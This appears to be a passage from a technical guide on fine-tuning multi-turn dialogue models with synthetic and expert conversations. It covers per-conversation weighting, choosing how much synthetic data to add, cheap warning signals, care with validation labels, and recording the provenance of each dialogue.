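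Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026) formalize the trade-off for conversations in which a model has to complete a task in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*. Their upper limit on how long the trained model will take is the sum of three terms. The first is its weighted performance on the training conversations, the second shrinks as the effective number of training conversations grows, and the third measures how far the weighted mixture of tasks is from the real one. Giving more weight to the best conversations lowers the first term but raises the second. Adding synthetic conversations lowers the second but can raise the third.

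Their method learns a separate weight for each conversation. A small component assigns the weights, the model trains on the weighted data, and the component then adjusts the weights to improve results on real validation tasks. This worked better than weighting all conversations equally. It raised the weight of synthetic conversations that resembled the real ones and lowered the weight of some poor human ones. But with only 20 or 30 expert conversations for validation, a method this flexible could overfit to them, so it is safer to try three or four values of a single weight for all the expert data.

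### When to stop adding

The simplest way to choose how many synthetic dialogues to add is to train models with increasing numbers of them, say 0, 100, 200, 400 and 800, and score each model on the real validation conversations. Training each model several times from different random starting points shows how much scores vary by chance. If going from 200 to 400 improves the score by less than that variation, 200 is enough. The effort saved can go into more expert labels, or into new case descriptions if the synthetic dialogues have become repetitive.

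With several synthetic sources, dataset builders can find the point where adding more data from each one stops helping, then try combinations. *BAP v2* (2025), a paper on models that follow building instructions in Minecraft, did this with three synthetic sets and chose the combination that worked best on the human dialogues the model was meant for.

Banerjee and colleagues looked for an early warning that costs less than a full evaluation. The share of answers that end mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5% in the model whose win rate on helpfulness fell at $1,000. A sharp rise is a reason to run the full evaluation, but a steady rate proves little. The measure will also give false alarms for models trained on text that often lacks a final full stop.

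The labels on the real validation and test conversations need more care than any others in the project, because a wrong test label can hide an improvement. Having two experts label these conversations is worthwhile even if only one labels the training data.

### Recording what is synthetic

Huang and colleagues' article blurs the distinction between real and synthetic dialogues. Its methods section describes using GPT-4 to enlarge AnnoMI, but its discussion refers to "nearly 600 real MI dialogues". A reader who relied on that description could use the enlarged set as held-out real data, or as seed data for another round of generation.

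Each dialogue should therefore have its own record, stored in the same file as the text:

- who wrote each side, with the name and version of any model and the date
- the prompt, and the identities of the real conversations behind it
- who or what assigned each label, and whether an expert checked or changed it
- whether it belongs to the training, validation or test set, and its weight in training

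The record should be stored with the dialogue, because a note in the accompanying article won't be included when someone copies part of the corpus into another one.
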